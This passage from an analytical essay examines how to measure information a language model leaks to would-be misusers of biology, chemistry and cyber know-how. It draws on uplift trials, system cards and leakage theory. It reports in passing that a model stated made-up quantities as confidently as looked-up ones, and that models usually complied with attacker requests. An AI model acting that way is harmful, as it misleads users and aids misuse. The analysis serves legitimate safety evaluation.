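The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to language models makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimate the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Participants with language models also got further before failing, with a higher completion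 rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

If leakage depends on the prior as strongly as the IIL curve implies, participants who knew more biology at the start should have gained either more or less than the others. The researchers checked this on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the rest. They found no sign that prior experience with biology (P = 0.27) or with language models (P = 0.12) changed the effect of the models.

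That is weak evidence that prior knowledge makes no difference. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and 84% of participants scored 10 or lower on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so it compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. The trial's range of experience was too narrow to test this.

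The participants also differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, although both groups were called novices. Half of these participants came from biological fields. They were new to laboratory work, but their priors on a written biology question might have been well above those of an English graduate.

Few people predicted the baseline correctly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast for the internet-only control group was 12%, nearly double the actual 6.6%. The virology experts were the least accurate, with a median of 30%. The trial's planners had assumed 18.8%, but they underestimated the control group on one task they expected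 to be hard, which 55% of the group completed.

METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti is a senior author of the trial, regards the measured baseline as one of the trial's most useful results, because novice ability had been a major point of disagreement. The virologists' median estimate was about four and a half times too high, so other specialists asked to imagine a novice prior may also overestimate it. An overestimate of that size would lower the log ratio by 1.5 nats, whatever the final belief.

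### Why accurate answers did not lead to finished work

The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They also warn against directly comparing uplift figures from studies that range from written tests to laboratory work, and that warning applies to the figures of 4.16 and 1.42.

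Tacit knowledge explains why so few people finished, but it is a poorer explanation of why the two groups finished at such similar rates. Suppose a beginner has to find the right answer, with probability K, and then carry it out, with probability H. The chance of success is K × H. If models change K from K₀ to K₁ and leave H alone, the ratio of success rates with and without models is

(K₁ × H) / (K₀ × H) = K₁ / K₀

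Participants' hands-on skill cancels out in the ratio of success rates with and without the models. If the models had multiplied participants' chance of finding the right answer by 3.5, as they did accuracy on the written tests, the success rate should also have risen by a factor of 3.5. The pooled estimate is a factor of 1.42, and even the top of its interval, 2.62, is below 3.5.

This reasoning assumes that hands-on skill is unrelated to who benefits from the models. It would fail if the people who needed a model to find the right answer were also the worst at putting it into practice. If the assumption is roughly right, the models must have added less to people's knowledge in the laboratory than in the written tests.

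A higher baseline could explain this. If beginners can already find the right answer on the internet 70% of the time, a model can raise their success rate by a factor of at most 1.43. Common laboratory techniques are probably easier to look up than the answers to a hard benchmark, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Bad advice is the other likely cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a good deal of it. They first examined the choice of materials and method, which participants could make before touching any equipment. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several candidates, only some of which were right. In their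 final attempts, 27 participants used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. But about half of the 60 were acting on a wrong answer after weeks with the models, so mistaken beliefs caused some of the laboratory failures.

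In this recount, 29 of 60 participants (48%) acted on the correct answer, which is close to a measurement of a posterior. Estimating leakage would also require the same recount for the internet-only group. The original analysis found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which would suggest little leakage at this step, but it used the same generous way of counting.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own years in laboratories rather than a trial, but the 41% figure gives it some support.

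The written trial is a much better source for a prior over answers. Its controls answered questions, so their 5% at least approximates their average belief in the correct answer. The laboratory controls' 6.6% is the share of people who completed a long chain of decisions and manual steps, and many different priors could produce it. If the workflow depended only on independent decisions, participants would have had to get each one right about 40% of the time if there were three, or about 76% if there were ten. On a single question with a final belief of 0.95, those priors give leakages of 0.81 and 0.21 nats. Entering 0.066 as the prior would give 2.53 nats, which has no basis in what the participants believed.

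The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether beginners can do harm. IIL does not measure this, and it would be high even if a model leaked the whole answer to someone who couldn't use it.

### Later trials and newer models

Other trials show a similar split between written and practical work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9), close to the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues. The institute is more confident than others about practical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion, from internal studies, that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. But uplift also depends on how many would have succeeded without one.

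The research organisation RAND ran a cybersecurity trial between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants at several skill levels. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI, and that most uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, where AI seemed to give them the basic skills or the motivation to carry on.

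Chan and colleagues ask for this kind of breakdown by user group, and it suggests larger gains for novices. However, percentage points measure the gain in probability. The log ratio could rank the two groups differently, depending on how many people in each would have finished without AI.

All the models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier. METR counts four frontier models that came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They also found that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling badly written prompts, which matters most for beginners. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of participants with models to complete the workflow in a 2026 repeat, which now looks low.

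A better model raises the belief that a beginner ends up with, but as older models become freely available, they raise the belief that a beginner starts with, so each new model doesn't necessarily leak more. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the control group last year's models.

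## The expert prior: when a small measured gain matters

An expert prior represents an attacker who trained in the field and already gives the correct answer a high probability. In the earlier examples, that probability was 0.90, and a model that raised it to 0.95 leaked only 0.05 nats. A developer might decide from figures like these to stop worrying about experts. That decision assumes that an expert already knows the answer and that a response can add only what its reader didn't know, in which case almost nothing leaks.

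The argument is sound for a single question that the expert can already answer. It is weaker for tasks that need many answers, because the expert will usually get a few of them wrong.

### What training takes away from a reply

Saeidian and colleagues give the second premise an exact form. Suppose an attacker already holds some side information z, such as the contents of a university course, when a response y arrives. Then

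leakage of y to an attacker who knows z = leakage of y − i(y; z)

where i(y; z) = log[P(y | z) / P(y)]. This last term is the information that y and z share. It is large when someone who knows z would have expected the response anyway.

The measure takes the largest log ratio across all possible answers, but the equation also holds for the correct answer's log ratio alone, and the proof for that case is short. By Bayes' rule, the log ratio for an attacker without z is log[P(y | correct answer) / P(y)]. For an attacker with z, both probabilities are also conditioned on z. The result assumes that z doesn't help predict the response once the correct answer is known, so the numerator stays the same. The denominator changes from P(y) to P(y | z), and the two log ratios therefore differ by i(y; z).

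The reply with a strength of 10 in the earlier table has a log ratio of 1.12 nats for someone who starts at 0.25. If a course first raises that person's belief to 0.90, the log ratio of the same reply falls to 0.09 nats. The difference of 1.03 nats is the overlap between the reply and the course.

Suppose a specialist's training taught them a mistaken theory, so they assign the correct answer a probability of only 0.02. The reply surprises them more than it would surprise an untrained reader. The shared term is −1.01 nats, and the log ratio rises to 2.14. Side information therefore lowers leakage only when it supports the same answer as the reply.

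The independence assumption often fails in a real conversation. An expert's training affects which questions they ask, and so which replies they get, even when the correct answer is the same. The equation is safest to use with a fixed transcript that everyone understands equally well.

A low leakage figure for experts is also weak evidence that leakage to other people is low. Saeidian and colleagues recall an earlier comparison of three privacy definitions, each meant to protect a database against an attacker who knew a different amount about it. A database that met the definition for the most knowledgeable attacker could leak more to attackers who knew less. A developer who tested a model only on specialists could similarly underestimate how much it leaks to people with less expertise.

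### Twenty right answers

Suppose a task succeeds only if all 20 of its questions are answered correctly, and errors are independent. An expert who gets 90% of the questions right will complete the task with probability 0.90²⁰, or 12%. If a model raises the expert's accuracy to 95%, the probability becomes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The expert's chance of success triples, although the IIL on a typical question is only 0.05 nats.

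| Correct answers needed | Success at 90% each | Success at 95% each | Gain, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 | 1.31 |
| 13 | 25% | 51% | 26 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 | 2.95 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 223 |

The ratio keeps growing with the length of the task, because log ratios add up across independent questions, but the gain in probability peaks at about 13 answers and then shrinks. On a task with 100 answers, the model makes the expert more than 200 times as likely to succeed, but the expert still nearly always fails.

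The choice between scoring questions and tasks can also reverse the ranking of novices and experts. In the next table, both attackers read a reply of strength 10 on each of the 20 questions. The last three columns treat the full list of correct answers as a single hazardous answer.

| Attacker (illustration) | Prior per question | IIL per question, nats | Prior on the full list | Posterior on the full list | IIL for the full list, nats |
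|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25 | 0.87 | about one in a trillion | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.09 | 12% | 80% | 1.51 |

The novice's leakage is about nine times the expert's when scored by question, but only about a thirteenth of the expert's when scored by task. The expert ends up with a plan that is probably right throughout, while the novice has a list of answers that are each likely to be right but almost no reason to trust the whole list.

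These results depend heavily on the 20 answers being independent. If one gap in the expert's training decided all 20, the chance of success would rise from 90% to 95%, and the gain would again be only five points. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. Many also let people notice a failed step and repeat it, so each wrong answer matters less.

The rise from 12% to 36% also depends on 0.90 being the share of questions the expert gets right. If the expert instead held a belief of 0.90 in each of the 20 correct answers, they would choose all of them without help, and a rise to 0.95 would only add confidence. The improvement in the example has to come from questions the expert would otherwise get wrong.

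### The answers an expert is missing

An average prior of 0.90 can hide such questions. Suppose an expert gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 18 of the 20 questions and 0.09 on the other two. The average is exactly 0.90. Without help, this expert would probably get both of the hard questions wrong and fail. Suppose a model then raises the probability to 0.95 on each of those two questions and teaches the expert nothing else. The probability the expert gives to the full list of correct answers rises from 0.7% to 75%.

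The leakage is 2.24 nats on each of the two hard questions and 0.22 nats when averaged over all 20 questions. If the evaluator averages the expert's beliefs first and then calculates IIL, the result is 0.09 nats. The same conversation could look like a serious leak or a trivial one, depending on when the evaluator takes the average.

Real experts may have more gaps than this one. On the virology test that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, experts without models scored about 22%. The test's designers had tried to make it easy for them by giving each expert only questions from subfields in which they claimed expertise, according to a January 2026 interview that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Even teams of experts scored only about 40%.

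Because the marking is all-or-nothing, a low score doesn't mean the experts knew nothing useful. Still, a prior of 0.90 is hard to defend on questions like these. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in 2026, and it scored 57%. If experts adopted its answers with 57% confidence, their average belief would rise from 0.22 to 0.57. The IIL would be at least 0.54 nats, about ten times the figure in the standard expert example.

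More than a dozen experts in biology and chemistry tried to use Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, to plan hypothetical catastrophes, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

Several of these experts independently concluded that the model helped most where they knew least. One warned that this impression might be partly false, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. If so, some of the help they reported was wrong answers they couldn't recognise as wrong, and their ratings overstate the leakage.

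### Checking an answer and carrying it out

An expert who doesn't know an answer may still be able to recognise a bad one. This skill is separate from the prior, and it can matter more. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and neither a beginner nor an expert has any idea of the answers beforehand. The beginner accepts everything and ends up right 70% of the time. The expert spots three-quarters of the wrong answers and asks again, and each new answer is again right 70% of the time. The expert's final rate is

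0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.90

Over 20 independent questions, the beginner has a 0.08% chance of getting them all right and the expert has a 13% chance. Both started with the same prior and used the same model. The example favors the expert because it assumes the expert never rejects a correct answer and the model doesn't repeat its mistakes.

Tests of Anthropic's later models suggest that checking matters a great deal. The system card released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 reports that chemists found the model gave quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, interpolated them or made them up. The chemists could tell which were which only by doing an independent calculation. A beginner who could not do that calculation would have had to trust them all.

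In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model readily revised its overoptimistic plans when challenged.

Experts are also better at acting on a correct answer. In the earlier laboratory calculation, hands-on skill (H) cancelled out of the ratio of success rates. It does not cancel out of the difference, which also depends on how far a model raises the chance of finding the right answer (K):

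(K₁ − K₀) × H

In a hypothetical case, an expert can carry out a correct answer 80% of the time and a beginner 5% of the time. A model that raises the expert's K from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 4 percentage points to the expert's chance of success. A model that raises the beginner's K from 0.25 to 0.95 adds 3.5 percentage points to the beginner's chance. The expert's gain is slightly larger, although the beginner's IIL is about 25 times the expert's.

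### Trials with trained scientists

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early trial that compared experts and students. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, which expert graders scored without knowing who had used the model.

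Experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the model raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the trial was large enough to detect only very big effects.

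If the redundancy argument is right, experts should gain less than students, so the result counts slightly against it. However, OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version. By one rough count, refusals appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around them. The experts also asked more detailed questions. The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from that of using a model that refused less often.

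Its scoring also compounded errors. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that category. A model that supplied one missing step could therefore raise an expert's score by more than that step was worth, much as filling a gap does in the 20-answer example.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a task that resembles the example even more closely. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders checked 18 critical points, and an error at any one would have made the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those from a control group of six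 who had only the internet.

These averages imply that participants got 63% of the critical points right with the older model and 76% with the newer one. If the points were independent and equally hard, the chance of a protocol without critical errors would have risen from 0.03% to 0.7%, a factor of about 27. Nobody produced such a protocol, and the best one had two critical errors. Anthropic had said that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. Under the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 would mean a 15% chance of a protocol without critical errors.

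The trial also weakens the idea that any trained scientist can improve on a model's work. In five runs without human participants, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. A PhD in biology may not be enough to check answers in an unfamiliar specialty. These participants were experts compared with the novices in earlier trials, but their priors on many of the 18 points were probably well below 0.90.

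Another ten biologists of the same kind used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Independent graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. By contrast, the specialists who rated the model from 0 to 4 mostly reached plans that they judged had only narrow gaps. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies abilities people already have. The comparison is weak because the specialists judged their own plans, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts can find workable routes to such harm anyway. A proper test would have needed a control group of specialists working without the model.

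In the June trials, seven chemists with PhDs worked with Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant benefit over the internet-only group, but with ten participants the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Across its chemistry tests, Anthropic also found that the model provided more capability to users with more scientific expertise, which is the opposite of what the redundancy argument implies.

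In a defensive exercise on protecting crops, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three plant disease teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

That conclusion needs caution, because two generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good. No teams worked without the model for comparison, so nobody knows how large the difference between specialists and generalists would have been without it. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists scored slightly higher, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed, but the graders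 still could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

The exercise gives a reason to doubt the first premise of the redundancy argument. The teams had 16 hours, and the June graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Whether an expert "already knows" an answer depends on how much time the baseline allows for finding it. An expert might have a prior of 0.95 after two months of research but only 0.30 after two days. If the model takes the expert to 0.95 within those two days, the IIL is 1.10 nats against the two-day baseline and zero against the two-month one. The graders' figures are estimates, not measurements, and OpenAI found no time savings in its trial of GPT-4, although the strongest models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4 was.

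Developers can also miss gains to experts when they base their safety thresholds on whether a model can replace an expert. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In June it decided that Mythos 5 could not, though less clearly than earlier models. It also judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. Such teams already have much of that expertise, so testing whether a model can replace a specialist is a poor way to measure how much it helps them.

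Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell below the same threshold, partly because people need significant expertise to catch its mistakes. That reason is much less reassuring when the attacker is a specialist rather than a novice. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out how much such judgements depend on human-run evaluations. One exercise had five teams and another had three chemists, one of whom rated the model 0 while the other two rated it comparable to a specialist, so a few different participants could have changed the results.

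### Skill, difficulty and cyberattacks

Moulange argued in the interview with Wiblin that AI gives the largest boost to people of middling ability, such as PhD students and skilled individuals, and that safety tests have paid too much attention to novices. He said most studies up to then had found little evidence that AI helped novices. A month later, the written trial by Zhang and colleagues found a large effect, which weakens that part of his case.

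Wiblin explained the idea with an S-shaped curve of success against expertise. People at the bottom fail even with advice, people at the top succeed without it, and those on the steep middle part gain most. If advice multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor, their gains in probability follow the pattern described in the earlier section on priors, applied here to a whole task.

An expert's gain can look tiny on each question and still be large on the whole task, because the two sit on different parts of the curve. In the 20-answer example, the expert starts with a 90% chance of getting each question right, near the flat top, but a 12% chance of completing the task, on the steep part. Wiblin also pointed out that the curve moves with difficulty. For the hardest projects, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to success for AI to make the difference, while for the simplest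 attacks novices may gain most. RAND's cybersecurity trial fits this, since novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest challenge and hardly anyone finished the harder ones.

Cybersecurity researchers have also asked whether AI creates new attackers or mainly helps existing ones. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that AI help with writing phishing messages, which deceive people into giving up passwords or money, adds few new attackers. Language models write these messages well, but writing is only a small part of a phishing operation, which still needs considerable infrastructure and expertise.

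Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite crime figures as support. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count fell sharply that spring, when a free service for registering website names closed. These figures suggest that attackers were not limited by a shortage of well-written messages. However, the figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

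Even if Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right about newcomers, established criminals could still benefit. These criminals already have the infrastructure, so a cheaper way to write messages is immediately useful to them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list lower costs and the ability to reach many victims at once among the reasons for attackers to adopt AI. IIL would miss both benefits, because a criminal who already knows how to write a convincing message learns nothing from the model's version.

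The same study tested models as assistants for attackers, using 100 realistic technical requests. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the overall risk as moderate because the help gave attackers limited practical advantages. Here too, skilled attackers probably benefit more, because they can test the answers and discard the bad ones.

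Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm from a wider range of attacks. They built nine scenarios, with attackers who ranged in skill from amateurs to state agencies. In each, the expected harm depends on the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Estimators then judged how AI would change each factor compared with a world in which attackers used it little or not at all.

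In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. They did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increases. A prior on the correct answer mainly concerns the chance of success, so an evaluator who looks only at leakage would miss attackers who gain by trying more often or choosing larger targets.

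We would expect a mixed pattern from the S-shaped curve if the scenarios differ in difficulty, but the estimates are too rough to test this. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, and language models role-playing as experts made them for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

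## The worst-case prior: which attacker gains most

Novices gain more than experts in some trials and less in others, so a developer who tests against only one group may miss the larger leak. A developer can instead define a set of attackers and cap the leakage for whichever one gains most. The worst-case prior is the prior of the attacker in that set for whom the chosen measure of leakage is largest. Which attacker that is depends heavily on the measure. Under different measures, the same response can be most useful to someone who knows nothing, to someone torn between two answers, or to an expert who needs slightly more confidence before acting.

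### A limit that covers a set of attackers

Glukhov and colleagues state such a limit as a condition on a model's safeguards, which they call information censorship. The developer chooses a hazardous question, a set of attacker priors Φ, a number of exchanges k and a leakage limit ε. The safeguards meet the condition if

sup E[IIL] ≤ ε

Here E[IIL] is the expected IIL, averaged over the replies the model might give. The supremum, written sup, is taken over every prior in Φ and every set of k questions. It is the smallest number that no attacker's expected IIL exceeds, and it equals the maximum whenever some attacker reaches it.

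The condition takes the worst case over the attacker's beliefs and questions, but averages over the model's replies. Suppose a model refuses a hazardous question 999 times in 1,000 and answers it fully once. If the refusals reveal nothing, an attacker who initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25 has an expected IIL of only 0.0014 nats, although one user in a thousand gets the full answer.

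The supremum also pairs the most affected prior with the most effective questions, a combination that perhaps no real attacker has, so the limit is cautious. Someone who knows nothing about a field will rarely ask what a specialist would ask, though they could get the questions from a friend or another model.

### Why Φ cannot include every prior

If an attacker's final belief is fixed, IIL grows without bound as the prior falls toward zero, so a low enough prior will push it past any limit the developer chooses. At a final belief of 0.95, each tenfold fall in the prior adds 0.95 × ln 10, or 2.19 nats. A prior of one in a million gives 13.1 nats, and a prior of one in a billion gives 19.6.

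These attackers need extremely strong evidence. Raising a belief from one in a million to 0.95 takes a reply with a strength of about 19 million. If the strength of replies is capped, IIL has a finite peak, as on the fixed-evidence curve. But if a reply states the answer and fully convinces the attacker, the final belief is 1 and IIL is −ln p₀, which grows without limit as the prior falls.

Standard measures of information avoid this problem because they also average over the possible secrets, weighting each by its prior probability p₀. When a reply reveals the secret completely, each possible value therefore contributes p₀ × (−ln p₀), at most 0.37 nats, to the average. A hazardous question has one correct answer, however unlikely the attacker thinks it is. Expected IIL averages over the model's actual replies, so a low prior doesn't reduce the weight of the correct answer.

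Glukhov and colleagues propose a safeguard that passes on the model's reply with probability ε divided by the worst-case leakage, and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty message. If the worst-case leakage were infinite, the safeguard would be useless because it would never pass on a reply.

The simplest restriction on Φ is a floor, c, on the probability each prior assigns to the correct answer. IIL then can't exceed −ln c, which is 4.61 nats for a floor of 0.01. If the model sometimes states the answer convincingly, the worst-case prior assigns it a probability of exactly c. By choosing c, the evaluator therefore chooses the worst-case attacker, and a different c would give a different IIL.

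Privacy researchers restrict their sets in similar ways. In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) define a guarantee that holds for every distribution in a chosen set. The set might include only databases with independent records, or only distributions that keep the probability of some property between stated bounds. A designer who can safely assume more can use a smaller set and release more useful data. Saeidian and colleagues also exclude any attacker who gives zero probability to something that could be true, which rules out a beginner who is certain of a wrong answer.

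### One response and several worst-case attackers

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and a model names the correct one with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. The attacker knows these rates.

A common measure of the leak compares the attacker's chance of guessing correctly before and after the response. The uniform guesser's chance rises from 0.25 to 0.70, a factor of 2.8. The logarithm of this factor, called min-entropy leakage, is 1.03 nats.

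No attacker can do better than the uniform guesser on this measure. Let π(x) be the attacker's prior on answer x, and let P(y|x) be the probability of response y when x is correct. Before the response, the attacker's chance of success is the largest π(x). Afterwards it is

Σ_y max_x π(x) P(y|x)

Replacing every π(x) with the largest one can only increase this sum. The chance of success therefore grows by a factor of at most Σ_y max_x P(y|x), and the uniform guesser reaches this limit because all of that attacker's π(x) are equal. The capacity, meaning the largest leakage under any prior, is

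capacity = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

In the example, the largest probability for each of the four responses is 0.7, and these add up to 2.8. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) gives this formula and the more general result that the same number limits attackers with many other goals.

Some attackers favour A and divide the rest of their belief evenly among B, C and D. If their prior on A is between 0.25 and 0.70, their best strategy is to accept the model's answer, which is right 70% of the time. An attacker who starts at 0.35 therefore doubles the chance of success. Above 0.70, the attacker's own opinion is more reliable than the model's, so the model multiplies the chance of success by exactly 1.

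An expert with a prior of 0.90 is well past that point. If the model names A, the expert's belief in A rises to 0.98. If the model names B, it falls to 0.75, but A remains the best guess. The expert always chooses A and is right 90% of the time, with or without the model.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, describe the general case. If one answer keeps a probability of at least one half after every possible response, the responses never improve the attacker's guess about the secret or about any fixed property of it, such as whether the answer is in the first half of the list. The responses may still carry information, as they do here by raising or lowering the expert's belief.

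### When the attacker's goal changes the answer

Those changes in belief can matter to an attacker deciding whether to act. Suppose acting on the right answer is worth 1 to the attacker, acting on a wrong one is worth −19, and doing nothing is worth 0. The attacker then gains on average from acting only if they are more than 95% confident in their answer.

Without the model, the expert would expect to lose 1.0 by acting, and so does nothing. If the model's answer is A, the expert's belief in A rises to 0.98 and the expected gain from acting is 0.69. The expert expects that answer 64% of the time, so access to the model is worth 0.44 on average. The uniform guesser's belief never exceeds 0.70, so this attacker never acts and gains nothing. The expert is therefore the greater concern under this measure, despite gaining nothing when the measure was the number of correct guesses.

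Researchers call a table of payoffs like this a gain function, and the resulting leakage g-leakage. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of capacity. An analyst can fix the attacker's goal and search for the worst prior, fix the prior and search for the worst goal, or search over both. Information censorship is closest to the first kind, because using IIL fixes how the developer scores success and Φ supplies the priors.

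As long as no gain is negative, the capacity for plain guessing limits every attacker, so the response in the example can multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 2.8. This limit doesn't apply to the attacker who loses 19 for a mistake. Their expected gain rises from 0 to 0.44, which no finite factor can describe. The exception matters for misuse because someone planning a costly or dangerous act probably has a lot to lose from a wrong answer.

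Even the expert can reach the factor of 2.8 with a suitable goal. Suppose answer A comes in 27 equally likely versions, the other answers come in one version each, and the expert must name the exact version. The expert's prior of 0.90 on A then gives each version a probability of 1 in 30, the same as B, C or D. The expert's best guess is right 3.3% of the time without the model and 9.3% of the time with it, or 2.8 times as often. Most of the improvement comes from switching to B, C or D when the model outputs one of them.

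Issa and colleagues use this kind of splitting to define maximal leakage, the largest logarithmic increase in the attacker's chance of guessing anything related to the secret, including details chosen partly at random. They prove that it equals the capacity and is the same for every prior that gives each answer some chance. They want to assume as little as possible about the attacker, because a guarantee fails if its assumptions are false. For misuse, maximal leakage has the same drawback as the plain log ratio, because a large increase can still leave the attacker with almost no chance of success.

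### Leaks about questions the model never discussed

Capacity can also limit leaks about a secret that never appears in a conversation. In an example from Bordenabe and colleagues, a user has a one-letter password, A, B or C, and must change it to a different letter. Someone looking over the user's shoulder rules out one letter for the new password. If the old password still protects a second account, the onlooker's chance of guessing it rises from one third to one half, although the password-changing program never refers to that account.

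They call this collateral leakage and show that an analyst can put an upper bound on it without knowing what the other secret is. The result applies to an attacker who pieces together a hazardous answer from ordinary replies. If a reply reveals which of four values a textbook fact takes, and bears on the hazardous answer only through that fact, it can at most quadruple the attacker's chance of guessing the hazardous answer, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

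This limit is useful for one short reply but quickly loses its value as a conversation gets longer. Ten independent facts of this kind could multiply the attacker's chance by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. A developer could then say only that an attacker who began with a one-in-a-million chance might end up certain to succeed.

### Counting errors instead of successes

*Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) divides the attacker's chance of being wrong after seeing the response by the chance of being wrong before it. A value of 1 means the response didn't help, and 0 means it removed every error. Bayes security is the lowest value that any prior produces, so lower values mean less security.

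Measuring errors instead of successes changes the worst-case attacker. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the lowest value always occurs for someone who gives probability one half to each of the two answers that the responses separate best, and zero to the rest. That value is 1 minus the total variation distance between the response distributions under those two answers. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each response's probabilities under the two answers.

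In the earlier example, every pair of answers has a distance of 0.6, so Bayes security is 0.4. An attacker who thinks A and B are equally likely and rules out C and D reaches this value, but so does the uniform guesser, whose chance of error falls from 0.75 to 0.30. The two attackers' values differ for a second model, which can only distinguish A from B. It outputs the correct answer when that is A or B, and outputs A or B at random when the correct answer is C or D.

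| Response | Attacker | Chance of a correct guess, before and after | Success ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer 70% of the time | Uniform guesser | 0.25, 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| | Torn between A and B | 0.50, 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| | Expert, 0.90 on A | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Settles only A against B | Uniform guesser | 0.25, 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| | Torn between A and B | 0.50, 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |
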